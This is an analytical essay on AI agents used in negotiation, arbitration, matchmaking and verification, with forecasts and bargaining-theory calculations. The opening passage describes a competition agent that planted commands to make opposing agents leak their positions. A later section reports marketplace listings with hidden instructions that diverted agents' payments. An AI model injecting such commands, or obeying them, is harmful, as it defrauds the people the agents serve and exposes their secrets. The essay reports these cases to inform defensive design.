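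A more troubling entrant, Inject+Voss, planted commands in its messages that made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for better terms whenever an offer fell short of what it had learned. It kept more value than any other agent in the competition, but opposing agents rated the experience among the worst 4%, which lowered its overall rank. Outside a competition, a firm that buys only once from a supplier may not care how the supplier rates the experience. The agent's developer reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

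These results show that even a cheap model from 2024 could negotiate on several issues at once, but it could not reliably keep a secret from a hostile counterpart. Newer models may resist such attacks better, and a company considering agents should hire security testers to check.

Companies began using AI negotiators before that problem was solved. Vaccaro and colleagues cite Walmart, which in 2022 adopted a system from the company Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could never have handled one by one. Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* that year that the pilot's chatbot reached agreement with 64% of 89 suppliers, in 11 days on average. The chatbot negotiated with people, so there was no opposing agent to extract Walmart's limits. The pilot came before ChatGPT, which suggests that a willing buyer mattered more than the latest model.

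Walmart pays for an AI agent because it captures the gain, and nobody had been negotiating these contracts before. Other large buyers with thousands of small contracts are in the same position. A small supplier has less reason to pay for an agent, since it may renegotiate with Walmart only once a year. In the first wide use, therefore, probably only one side of a negotiation will have an AI agent. Agents on both sides, as in the employee marketplace Anthropic ran, will come to business later, and a mediator that both sides trust will come later still.

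Agents that accept terms without a human reading them also leave a poor record of what they agreed to. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that the AAA supports, computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the governing terms and ties it to the payment. National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* explains that the protocol makes the terms verifiable later but does not decide whether the agreement is enforceable. The protocol removes one fairly easy obstacle, but security and legal responsibility for an agent's mistakes will take longer to resolve.

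### Arbitration

One checkable definition of arrival for AI arbitration is that, in a single calendar year, human arbitrators across all providers sign at least 100 binding awards for which an AI system drafted both the outcome and the reasons. That is a low threshold for a country the size of the United States.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s tool handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. The tool summarises the claims and evidence in each side's written submissions, and each side can correct the summary. The tool then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. The AAA considers the tool unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts, according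 to the law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026).

National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA based its estimates of savings, about 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, on early testing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the AAA also expects a case that used to take 60–75 days to take 30–45, which would be a cut of 40–50%. Both sets of figures come from the AAA, which sells the service, and neither can be based on completed awards if there were none by March. They also omit how often the reviewing arbitrator finds the draft wrong, which is the number a losing party would care about most.

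The claimant pays $2,500, which covers administration and the human arbitrator, and a respondent with a counterclaim pays another $2,500, according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*. This fee is 2.5% of a $100,000 claim but 25% of a $10,000 one. Forethought imagines arbitration so cheap that people would sign contracts they now avoid for fear of a dispute. As long as a human must read each case, cheaper computing can't lower the price that far. The tool therefore suits a subcontractor owed $80,000 but does little for a homeowner owed $3,000.

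Quinn Emanuel gives the need for consent as one reason for the lack of awards. Both parties have to choose the AI process, either in their contract or after the dispute begins. If each side independently had a 30% chance of accepting, both would accept in only 9% of eligible disputes. The true share may be lower, because the party that owes money often benefits from delay and so has a reason to refuse.

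A clause in the contract avoids this problem but takes time to have an effect. If a builder and a client sign one in 2027 for a project that takes two years, their dispute may not reach the arbitrator until 2029. The AAA's other recent product, the Resolution Simulator, lets one party upload its own case and get a non-binding prediction of the result without the other party's consent. Tools that advise one side can therefore spread before tools that make decisions binding both.

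Consent is easiest to get when one party writes the contract and the other only signs it. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to eventually extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. Lawyers for workers already regard employment arbitration as tilted towards employers. If companies put the AI process into their standard terms, it could spread fastest among the people who had the least say in choosing it.

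The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), which presents a survey conducted with Jus Mundi, reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Experience may build trust, in which case the simulator will help sell the arbitrator. But the people who use AI may be the ones who already trusted it. The AAA also has a commercial interest in the first explanation, since it has a product to sell.

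In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award in a dispute over C$1,225,000 for housing services. Most of the legal basis the arbitrator cited was an article that nobody could trace and four court decisions that did not exist. Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law* reports that the court found he had delegated part of his authority to AI, but declined to condemn every award that an arbitrator drafts with AI.

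California's law goes further: from 1 January 2027, arbitrators "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). In the AAA's process, the AI proposes the outcome first, but the human arbitrator can rewrite the whole award. It is unclear whether this counts as delegation. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) notes that the statute leaves the boundary between assistance and delegation unresolved. The rule may also conflict with federal law. Before California passed the bill, David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act might override a categorical state ban.

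Courts can refuse to enforce a foreign arbitration award if the procedure departed from what the parties agreed. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* treats this as a danger for arbitrators who let AI do their reasoning. The risk seems lower for the AAA's tool, since the parties agreed in advance to an AI draft. Awards that no human signs are in a much weaker position. Brodies' *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026) points out that standard construction rules and contracts in Britain require the adjudicator to be a natural person. The main arbitral institutions that have issued guidance on AI also agree that the arbitrator must make the decision.

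In May 2026, Dechert expected the AAA to open the tool to other kinds of dispute later that year. In late October, Brodies still described it as a service for construction cases. The delay is modest, but it is a reason to give less weight to the provider's own timetable.

The probabilities in this paragraph are judgements. There is perhaps an 80% chance that the AAA or a competitor offers such a tool well beyond construction by the end of 2028. If that happens, there is perhaps a 60% chance that enough parties agree to use it. If both happen, there is perhaps a 90% chance that the law allows human-reviewed drafting in enough places. Multiplying these (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9) gives about a 43% chance of 100 awards in a single year by the end of 2028. The 60% estimate is the least certain. If large companies start to name the tool in their standard terms, it might rise to 90%, and the total to about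 65%. The chance that binding awards are routinely issued without a human signature by the same date is no more than about 5%, because both the law and the institutions would have to change direction.

### Confidential verification

Forethought lists its six technologies roughly in order of how achievable they are with present tools, and puts confidential verification last because it needs to be more reliable. A negotiating agent that gets a poor price in 5% of cases can still save its owner money, but an AI inspector that misses 5% of violations, or leaks one secret, may be worse than none, particularly if the other party can choose where to hide things.

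Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), found that states could eventually check each other's compliance with AI agreements by six largely independent routes, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They also found that some of the necessary technology had yet to be built or stress-tested.

One difficulty is that the party under inspection usually owns the computers. Attestation, which verifies what code those computers are running, depends on keys stored in the hardware. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, can extract such keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Unlike an ordinary thief, a government that operates its own data centre has that access every day.

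Forethought sets no date for a mature version and offers only low-confidence guesses about where early ones might appear. Its examples are checking that a company withheld only legally privileged documents from a lawsuit, proving financial health to an investor, and checking that a supplier's goods were ethically sourced. These would be much easier than checking an arms agreement, because the parties could hire a trusted company to run the auditor and a court could punish anyone who cheated.

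We estimate that limited commercial audits of this kind could be in regular use within two or three years. A version that rival states would stake their security on would probably take at least six. Three years would be quick for designing secure hardware and letting hostile experts attack it. Installing the hardware and negotiating inspection rules could easily take another three, even if both happened at the same time. Better AI models would shorten the software work but do less to speed up manufacturing, inspections or diplomacy.

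It is nearly as hard to say who will pay. An investor might pay for an audit of one company, but verifying an international agreement mostly benefits people other than the buyer. Some public money is already going into the wider problem, for example through ARIA's Scaling Trust programme.

### Whether commercial uses come first

Forethought expects commercial incentives to drive most of these tools, so it predicts that companies will adopt them before governments and the rest of society. The wealthy could also benefit first from tools that need a lot of computing. Forethought expects diplomacy to be slower than business and thinks agreements within very large groups, such as whole societies, may also come late. Confidential verification and structured transparency would lag partly because they need large upfront investments.

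The contrast between arbitration and the courts supports this. The AAA lets an AI system draft an entire award for a human to review. Guidelines adopted by Quebec's courts in 2026 let judges use generative AI to polish or translate text they have written, do administrative work and find information within specified sources. Judges may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*), and the courts have no approved secure tool. Part of this difference is legitimate, because the parties to an arbitration choose their procedure, while a criminal defendant cannot choose a different court.

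Bowling Green is a partial exception, because a public consultation there used AI before many companies had thought much about facilitation. Public bodies can evidently move early when a tool only collects opinions and an official still makes the final decision. Tools for collecting opinions at scale have therefore arrived well before tools for helping large groups reach agreement, the use Forethought regards as strategically important.

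The prediction about wealth fits negotiation better than arbitration. Walmart could buy an agent years before most of its suppliers had any use for one. The AAA began with low-value disputes, where a mistake costs less and the parties can least afford the usual process. Its $2,500 fee still keeps out people with very small claims, but because of the human reviewer rather than the computing costs that worried Forethought.

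Access also depends on who controls the platform. Rothschild and colleagues warn that, by default, large platforms will keep agents inside their own closed systems, because open competition between agents would threaten their existing business. A small firm might then have a good negotiating agent that can only deal with sellers the platform approves, a restriction that wouldn't show up in a count of how many people have an agent.

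Matchmaking fits the commercial pattern but starts slowly, because a small registry offers few possible matches. A registry with 100 users contains 4,950 possible pairs, while one with 10,000 contains about 50 million. Early users therefore get little in return for sharing sensitive data, so the first successful registries will probably serve narrow groups, such as investors or recruiters, who already pay to meet each other. Forethought thinks matchmaking will probably be adopted eventually but is less sure when.

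For structured transparency, current models are fairly good at spotting mismatches in records, but institutions have little reason to hand those records over. Inspectors who already have a legal right to the data could start now. Continuous access would often need a new law, and Forethought expects the affected institutions to resist it.

Diplomacy faces most of the obstacles at once. Governments want more secrecy than companies do, no court can make them keep a bargain, and each may distrust a mediator built in the other's country. Success in procurement would show that agents can find good trades, but it would not solve those three problems.

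### The forecasts by tool

The last column is judgement throughout, and assumes that no foundation, government or public-spirited builder makes a special effort.

| Tool | Best current evidence | Who pays | Main blocker | Likely course without intervention (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Habermas Machine experiments; the Bowling Green consultation | Whoever calls the meeting | Conveners who do not want to be bound by the result | Summaries and preparation common by 2028; binding group decisions rare |
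| Negotiation | Competition by Vaccaro and colleagues; Walmart's supplier contracts | Large buyers with many small contracts | Agents that leak secrets; unclear responsibility for mistakes | Wide use by large companies on one side of the table first; neutral mediators several years behind |
| Arbitration | The AAA's tool, with no award as of March 2026 according to Quinn Emanuel | Claimants, at $2,500 a case | Consent of both parties; rules against delegation | About a 43% chance of 100 human-signed awards in a year by the end of 2028; spread through standard contracts |
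| Matchmaking | Feasible with present models, on Forethought's assessment | Recruiters, investors and others who already pay for introductions | Too few early users; privacy | Narrow professional registries first, general ones much later |
| Structured transparency | Feasible in simple form, on Forethought's assessment | Oversight bodies | Legal access to records | Faster work by existing inspectors; little continuous monitoring |
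| Confidential verification | Six possible routes, some untested, according to Baker and colleagues | Investors for simple audits; governments or foundations for the rest | Hardware that the inspected party can tamper with | Limited commercial audits in two or three years; agreements between rival states at least six years away |

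## Finding the design choices that are still open

Large companies seem likely to adopt negotiating agents in the next few years, but those agents could still differ in whom they serve, what they remember and who can inspect them. A builder or funder who wants to influence these features first has to find out which of them are still open.

One way to find open design choices is to describe the demand without mentioning any feature, list the versions that would meet it, and ask who gains and who loses from each difference. Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon. A booking site's own agent could do it, and so could an agent that the traveller pays for and controls. Hotels that pay high commissions do better with the booking site's agent, but the traveller may get a worse room. This is a real design choice because both versions meet the demand but benefit different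 parties.

Many differences fail the test. Nearly everyone prefers an agent that replies in two seconds to one that takes a minute, so nobody needs to campaign for speed. Travellers might like the idea of an agent that refused to deal with any hotel that pays commissions, but it would find very few rooms. The list should include only versions that somebody has built or could plausibly sell, especially since Dafoe warns that two viable paths are hard to find.

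Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives a reason to expect choices of this kind wherever agents act for people. Nobody can write instructions that cover every case, just as nobody can write a complete contract, so an agent will sometimes choose differently from its user. Hadfield and Koh consider these differences inevitable but call the way we handle them a design choice. If the Lisbon hotel is full and the next one costs €30 more, the agent could guess what the traveller would want or stop and ask.

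This is a good argument that alternatives exist, but competition may still rule some of them out. So for each of the five choices below, it matters which version is most profitable and by how much. The judgements about commercial incentives are rough, because nobody seems to have measured them.

### Whether an agent serves its user or a platform

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) defines a "platform agent" as one that a platform company controls and runs in its own interest. It proposes instead an "agent advocate", which the user controls and which acts only for that user. An advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see what data it collects. Someone using an agent to book a single trip might not notice any difference between the two.

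Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer acting for one client, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker. A platform agent is a problem because its owner profits from where it steers the user, not because it goes between two parties, which Forethought's neutral mediator also does.

They expect platform agents to be the default. Platform companies already have the users and data on how those users work. These companies have also spent billions on AI models and need a return, and they can buy or undercut small rivals. Users like the convenience of a familiar service. After a few years, an agent has also stored so much information about its user that switching to another one means starting again.

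Users probably expect an assistant to be free, which adds to the pressure. Suppose an agent makes 20 purchases a year for someone, and sellers pay an average commission of $6. A platform can give the agent away and still collect $120 a year from sellers. A company whose agent represents only the user has to charge the user that $120 instead.

For businesses, the incentive is the opposite. A firm that spends $50 million a year with its suppliers saves $500,000 if its agent gets prices that are 1% lower, so it will pay for its own agent, as Walmart did. Commercial incentives therefore favour platform agents strongly for consumers and user-side agents fairly strongly for large companies. The incentives for small businesses that sell through a platform are closer to those for consumers.

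The advocate faces serious objections. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the problem of making an agent reliably loyal, that a company selling advocates could change direction once it has enough users, and that earlier attempts to decentralise digital services have often failed. They reply that agents, unlike earlier tools, can work across many services at once, which makes it easier to leave any one of them. This only helps if platforms let outside agents in, which they have good reason to resist.

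An advocate also needs a capable model. An advocate built on a model from Meta or Google would depend on a company whose revenue it threatens, so Kapoor and colleagues want publicly funded open models and cheap access to computing power. They doubt that users' own devices will be able to run a good enough model any time soon.

The paper is a position paper with no data on which kind of agent people would choose. Its case that platform agents are the default seems stronger than its case that advocates can replace them. However, Kapoor and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two, and some intermediate versions look easier to achieve. For example, a regulator could require every agent maker to let users take their agent's memory to a competitor. Platforms would dislike this rule but could still sell agents under it.

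### Central or decentralised matchmaking

Matchmaking software needs a way to search what people want and offer. In a central design, one company holds all the profiles and runs the searches. In a decentralised design, many small registries (or the users' own agents) hold the profiles and answer each other's queries. Forethought thinks both are possible and is not sure which is better, though it expects the decentralised one to be more portable.

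A central registry is easier to search and police, but anyone who takes control of it can see what a whole population wants. Decentralised registries reduce that danger but make it harder to notice criminals using them to find each other. Kapoor and colleagues accept that even loyal agents would need some matchmaking service, and argue that agents would be better than people at spotting a bad one and switching to another.

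The commercial pressure towards a central registry is strong. Splitting the registry of 10,000 users mentioned earlier into ten separate ones would cut the number of possible pairs from 50 million to about 5 million. If the ten registries answer each other's queries, all 50 million pairs are available again. The most important choice may therefore be whether registries connect to each other. Operators of small registries would want them to connect, but the operator of the largest would not.

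A registry's size may matter less for some kinds of match. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population on people's behalf but represent those people with small errors. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. The result is theoretical, and the number two is not meant as a practical guideline. But it suggests that a small registry with careful interviews could compete with a huge one at finding a business partner, though probably not at finding a plumber.

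### An experiment on market rules

Such rules may hardly matter once the agents are good enough. Researchers at Microsoft built a simulated market that allows a partial test (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). Each fictional customer and business had its own AI agent. The customers wanted Mexican food or a contractor, and the market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 and 300.

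A typical customer wanted one to three items at a business with one or two particular amenities, such as live music. The customer's agent searched the listings, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid for one. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of its items, and the customer gained that value minus the price paid. If anything was missing, the order was worth nothing and the customer lost the money. The researchers added up these gains and losses across all customers and repeated each experiment five times.

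They then varied the search rule. When the market gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. These agents did worse with a more realistic keyword search that returned pages of ten results, but the agents running on proprietary models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items and ignoring the amenities.

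Longer lists of search results left customers worse off. In the market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The restaurants and what customers wanted stayed the same, so the longer list must have caused the losses. Most agents contacted only a few of the listed businesses.

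Agents accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias when hiring contractors, but it still accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. A business in this market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its offer.

A market could hold all proposals until a deadline and then show them together. This would help small businesses with slow systems and hurt those that have paid for fast ones. A platform might prefer to sell the first place in the queue. The deadline rule would need its own test, but it is a good candidate for early work because it is cheap to build and has clear winners and losers.

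Some businesses in the experiment also put fake awards in their listings, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. A market that checked listings before showing them would mainly protect customers with weaker agents.

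These results are limited because the agents did not learn from earlier trades and all of the models date from 2025 or before. Newer models may well be better at waiting for a second offer. Losses also varied enormously between models, so a rule that is vital for one agent may hardly matter for another. Bansal and colleagues compared search rules, not owners, so the experiment can't settle whether a central registry is better than a decentralised one. But it is good evidence that whoever sets the search rules has a lot of influence over who gets the business.

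### What a mediator may learn and reveal

A neutral mediator needs only the two firms' limits to set a price for the travel packages. It must also know their priorities to find trade-offs on other terms, and it may need to see their accounts to catch a lie. Learning more lets it find better deals but increases the damage a leak would do.

The mediator's answer can also reveal secrets. Cognizant's program sets the price halfway between the two sides' declared limits, so a buyer that honestly declared $1,000 and paid $955 can work out that the seller's floor was 2 × 955 − 1,000, or $910, and use that figure in next year's negotiation. A mediator that only answers whether a deal is possible reveals less. But if a buyer knows that the floor is between $900 and $1,000 and can keep asking without commitment, it can find the floor to within a dollar in seven attempts by halving the range each time.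 The designer could limit the number of attempts, charge for each one, or make a "yes" binding.

Companies that run mediators have a very strong commercial incentive to keep each party's secrets from the other, because customers will insist on it. They have a much weaker incentive to deny themselves access to those secrets, because a record of what thousands of firms would really pay is valuable and customers cannot easily see whether the company has kept one. By default, we should expect mediators that hide each party's limits from the other but store them for the company that runs the service.

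### Why no mediator can have every good property

An ideal mediator would complete every deal that benefits both sides, make honesty each side's best policy, let either side walk away, and pay for itself. The theorem mentioned earlier, from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983), generally rules this combination out.

The theorem applies however capable the AI agents are. Whatever tactics two agents use, someone could build a mediator that asks both parties for their valuations, works out what the agents would have done, and imposes the same result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained by changing its agent's tactics in the original negotiation. A proof about honest reports therefore covers any bargaining between self-interested parties.

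In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's valuations are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer values the item more than the seller does in half the cases, by an average of 1/3, so completing every worthwhile deal would yield an expected gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

Both sides can profit from misreporting their valuations, so the rules have to leave each side enough of the gain to make honesty worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in this example, a voluntary and self-financing scheme can do this only if the gap between the two valuations averages at least 1/2 across completed deals. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average gap would be only 1/3. Some worthwhile deals therefore have to be given up, and the loss is smallest when those are the deals with the smallest gaps.

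If the scheme allows only deals with a gap of at least c, the average gap is (1 + 2c)/3, which reaches 1/2 when c = 1/4. The expected gain is then the integral of g(1 − g) from g = 1/4 to g = 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but these have the smallest gaps, so only about 16% of the value is lost.

A simple rule achieves this result. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. This is essentially Cognizant's rule. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite cite, a seller with valuation s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with valuation b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the seller's valuation is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade even though both could have gained.

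The table compares this with three other rules for the same example.

| Mediator's rule | Deals that happen | Expected total gain | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider pays a subsidy averaging 1/6 | Every worthwhile deal | 1/6 | 100% |
| Trade at the average of the two named prices | Gap of at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Trade at a fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's valuation below 1/2, buyer's above | 1/8 | 75% |
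| A broker without competitors maximises its profit | Gap of at least 1/2 | 1/12, of which the broker keeps half | 50% |

Under the subsidy, the buyer would pay the seller's stated valuation, the seller would receive the buyer's, and a foundation would pay the difference. Neither side could then gain by lying. But the foundation would spend 1/6 on average to raise the total gain from 9/64 to 1/6, which is $6.40 for each additional dollar of gain. Most of that money would go to the traders and so would not be wasted, but few funders would choose to spend it this way.

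With the fixed price, on the other hand, both sides can safely tell the truth without having to guess what the other will do, as Kang and Vondrák (2019) point out in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*. They also prove that when both valuations come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, a price set at the mean achieves at least half of the possible gain, though the mediator needs to know the mean. For people whose agents are worse than their opponents', it might be worth giving up 9 percentage points of the total for a rule that no agent can exploit.

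The figures for the broker come from applying Myerson and Satterthwaite's formulas to the example. A mediator that can charge what it likes earns the most by blocking all but the most valuable deals, and the buyer and seller together keep 1/24, less than a third of what they could have had. The commercial incentive to build this version is strong if customers have nowhere else to go, and much weaker if they can easily change mediators.

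Agents could do worse than the table suggests. Hadfield and Koh observe that people can choose an agent's preferences quite freely, and that an agent less eager to agree tends to get better terms. If both sides make their agents less eager, they may lose the gains from a deal. In the travel example, if each firm tells its agent to treat any gain below $50 as worthless, the buyer's agent will pay at most $950 and the seller's agent will accept no less than $960, so a deal worth $90 fails. A mediator could discourage this, for example by allowing only one offer from each side, but could not eliminate the incentive.

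Some of the assumptions the theorem depends on are also design choices. One is that either party can leave after learning its own valuation. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an earlier scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that completes every worthwhile deal without a subsidy, although some participants expect to lose by taking part. Two firms might accept such a scheme if they signed up for a year of deals in advance, because gains in some months could offset losses in others.

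Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, studied how far the result depends on the way people value money, and found that efficient trade is possible if preferences do not respond too much to private information. The result also assumes that there are only two traders. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long series of proofs that the losses disappear as the numbers of buyers and sellers become large, so a buyer that can approach fifty travel companies has less need of a sophisticated mediator.

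That helps less with talks between two governments or over a merger, where nobody can bring in fifty alternatives. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) lists patent portfolios, labour contracts and international agreements as examples of negotiations that cover several linked issues, and treats private information as a serious obstacle to good deals. In these negotiations, designers still have to decide whether to accept some failed deals, find a subsidy or ask the parties to commit in advance.

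### Whether anyone can audit agreements and logs

Designers can separate two features of an audit record: integrity (nobody can change the record without others noticing) and access (who can read it). A cryptographic fingerprint of the agents' messages, like the one the Legal Context Protocol makes of contract terms, provides integrity without revealing the contents. The mediator can also encrypt the messages and split the key, so that nobody can read them unless, say, a court and an independent trustee both agree.

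Workable designs for a mediator include one that keeps no records, one that gives records only to the parties, and one that keeps a sealed record for a court or competition authority. All three can find the same deals. The sealed record mainly benefits outsiders, such as customers whom two sellers might be overcharging, while the parties bear the cost and the risk of a leak.

Kapoor and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, in which agents' deals would pass through independent clearinghouses. They think it would be impractical to regulate billions of tiny transactions directly. A clearinghouse would check the agents' credentials, look for fraud and collusion, and offer recourse when something goes wrong. They do not expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because a platform bundles many functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. This is not very reassuring, because card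 networks also do a fairly narrow job and have a great deal of market power.

Companies want to be able to prove what they agreed, so they have a strong incentive to keep reliable records and probably need no further encouragement. They also have an incentive to oppose outside access, as was the case with the Clipper Chip. This incentive is mild for an honest firm and strong for one that wants to fix prices.

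Large buyers could change this without a new law. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents that hold certain credentials. If a retailer with thousands of suppliers required sealed records as one of those credentials, its suppliers would have to use mediators that keep such records. The retailer has a reason to require this, since it pays more when its suppliers collude.

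### Whether agent markets are walled off or open

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, considers markets in which AI agents trade with each other too fast for people to follow. It classifies these markets by whether someone planned them or they emerged on their own, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. At one extreme, AI agents take part in the existing economy using ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues think this is roughly where things are heading.

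One way to separate agents' trading from the wider economy is to give agents their own currency and restrict its exchange for real money. In one of the paper's examples, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way in return for agent currency from the other, and can spend it later on something its user cares about more. If the trading goes wrong, most of the losses are in agent currency rather than real money.

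The main argument for a wall is the risk of contagion. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. Tomašev and colleagues fear that agents negotiating at similar speeds could cause a crash that spreads to the wider economy. A wall would give people time to intervene.

A planned market could also give everyone the same starting budget, which would partly offset the advantage of people with better agents. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction among people with equal purchasing power. The auction succeeds if nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They admit that a more capable agent might still bid more effectively, and that the scheme does nothing for people who have no agent.

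Another difficulty is that equal budgets mean little if users can buy more credits for cash. If everyone starts with 100 credits and one user buys another 900, that user has ten times the purchasing power of any other user. But Tomašev and colleagues also say that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy real things for people. Equal budgets therefore seem workable only for resources that an institution already shares out, such as computing time at a university.

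Commercial incentives strongly favour open markets. A hotel wants money it can use to pay wages, and agents are valuable to their users because they can make real purchases. A wall would burden everyone inside it, while people who stayed out would also be protected from a crash. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property that no single actor controls, so changing it means solving a collective action problem. A lone builder has less influence over this choice than over the other four, at least at the scale of a whole economy.

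Barriers around a single sector or company are much easier to build. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high-risk sectors might require developers to test agents in a sealed market first, and a single regulator could order this. A company can also act alone by limiting its agents to, say, $5,000 of commitments a day until an employee has reviewed the deals. It has good commercial reasons to do so, since it would bear the first losses from a faulty agent.

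## Estimating how long a design choice stays open

A foundation that wants AI mediators to keep sealed records could start now, or it could wait two years to learn whether the records do more good than harm. By then, most firms may already use mediators that keep none. To decide when to start, the foundation needs to estimate how long the choice will stay open. The earlier calculation about approval steps helps little because it left out the increasing returns from wider adoption.

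### How QWERTY became the standard keyboard

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard, described in Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the type bars would jam less often. Remington took over production in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 machines with the layout. Rival machines avoided the jamming altogether, and some had a more sensible keyboard, such as the "Ideal" layout, whose home row of ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet the industry moved quickly to QWERTY in the 1890s, and between 1895 and 1905 even the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer it.

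David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the Remington keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices preferred machines that most typists could already use. Retraining typists was expensive, while fitting a different keyboard to a new machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers switched to the layout typists knew.

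The design of AI mediators could become hard to change in much the same way. A mediator is worth more to a buyer if the buyer's suppliers use it too (a network effect), and its makers learn from every negotiation. Other companies write procurement software and contract templates to fit it. Purchasing staff get used to it, and eventually a regulator may approve that type of mediator by name. Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. A software company might rewrite its templates in weeks, but a legislature could take years to change a statute.

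### Why timing matters in Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this kind of story mathematically, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and again in the better-known *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The numbers below are Arthur's, as the economic historian Douglas Puffert adapts them in *Path Dependence*, but here the product is mediators.

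Firms arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between mediators A and B. For half of them, A is worth 10 at the start and B is worth 8. The other half have the opposite preference. Every ten adoptions of a mediator make it worth 1 more to everyone. At first each firm chooses its favourite, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once either mediator leads by more than 20 firms, every later firm chooses the leader, including those that initially preferred the other.

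In a standard random walk, a lead of 21 firms takes 21², or 441, adoptions on average to appear. Until then, each extra firm that a funder brings to A raises A's chance of winning by the same 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points. After that, an extra firm makes no difference, and nobody can predict when that point will come.

Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect once the market has tipped toward one technology, so a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset. Expectations can make the market tip sooner, because firms that expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now. But if the benefits of wider adoption run out at some point, competing technologies can both survive.

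In another version of the model, all firms have the same preferences and the market still settles on the worse product. A's value starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Every firm takes A because it is better today, although B would be better for everyone once more than 30 firms used it. A funder could pay firms to choose B until it can compete without help. The funder would need to subsidise 20 firms at the outset, at a total cost of 63 units of value, but 50 firms after 90 have chosen A, at a cost of about 380.

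### Whether harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis would reply that B's owner can pay those subsidies itself, by selling below cost at first and raising the price later. As Puffert explains, they argued in 1995 that when people can foresee a better outcome and coordinate, they will usually reach it. If switching costs more than it gains, staying put is efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore doubted that harmful lock-in often persists where someone could fix it at a reasonable cost, and said nobody had demonstrated a real case.

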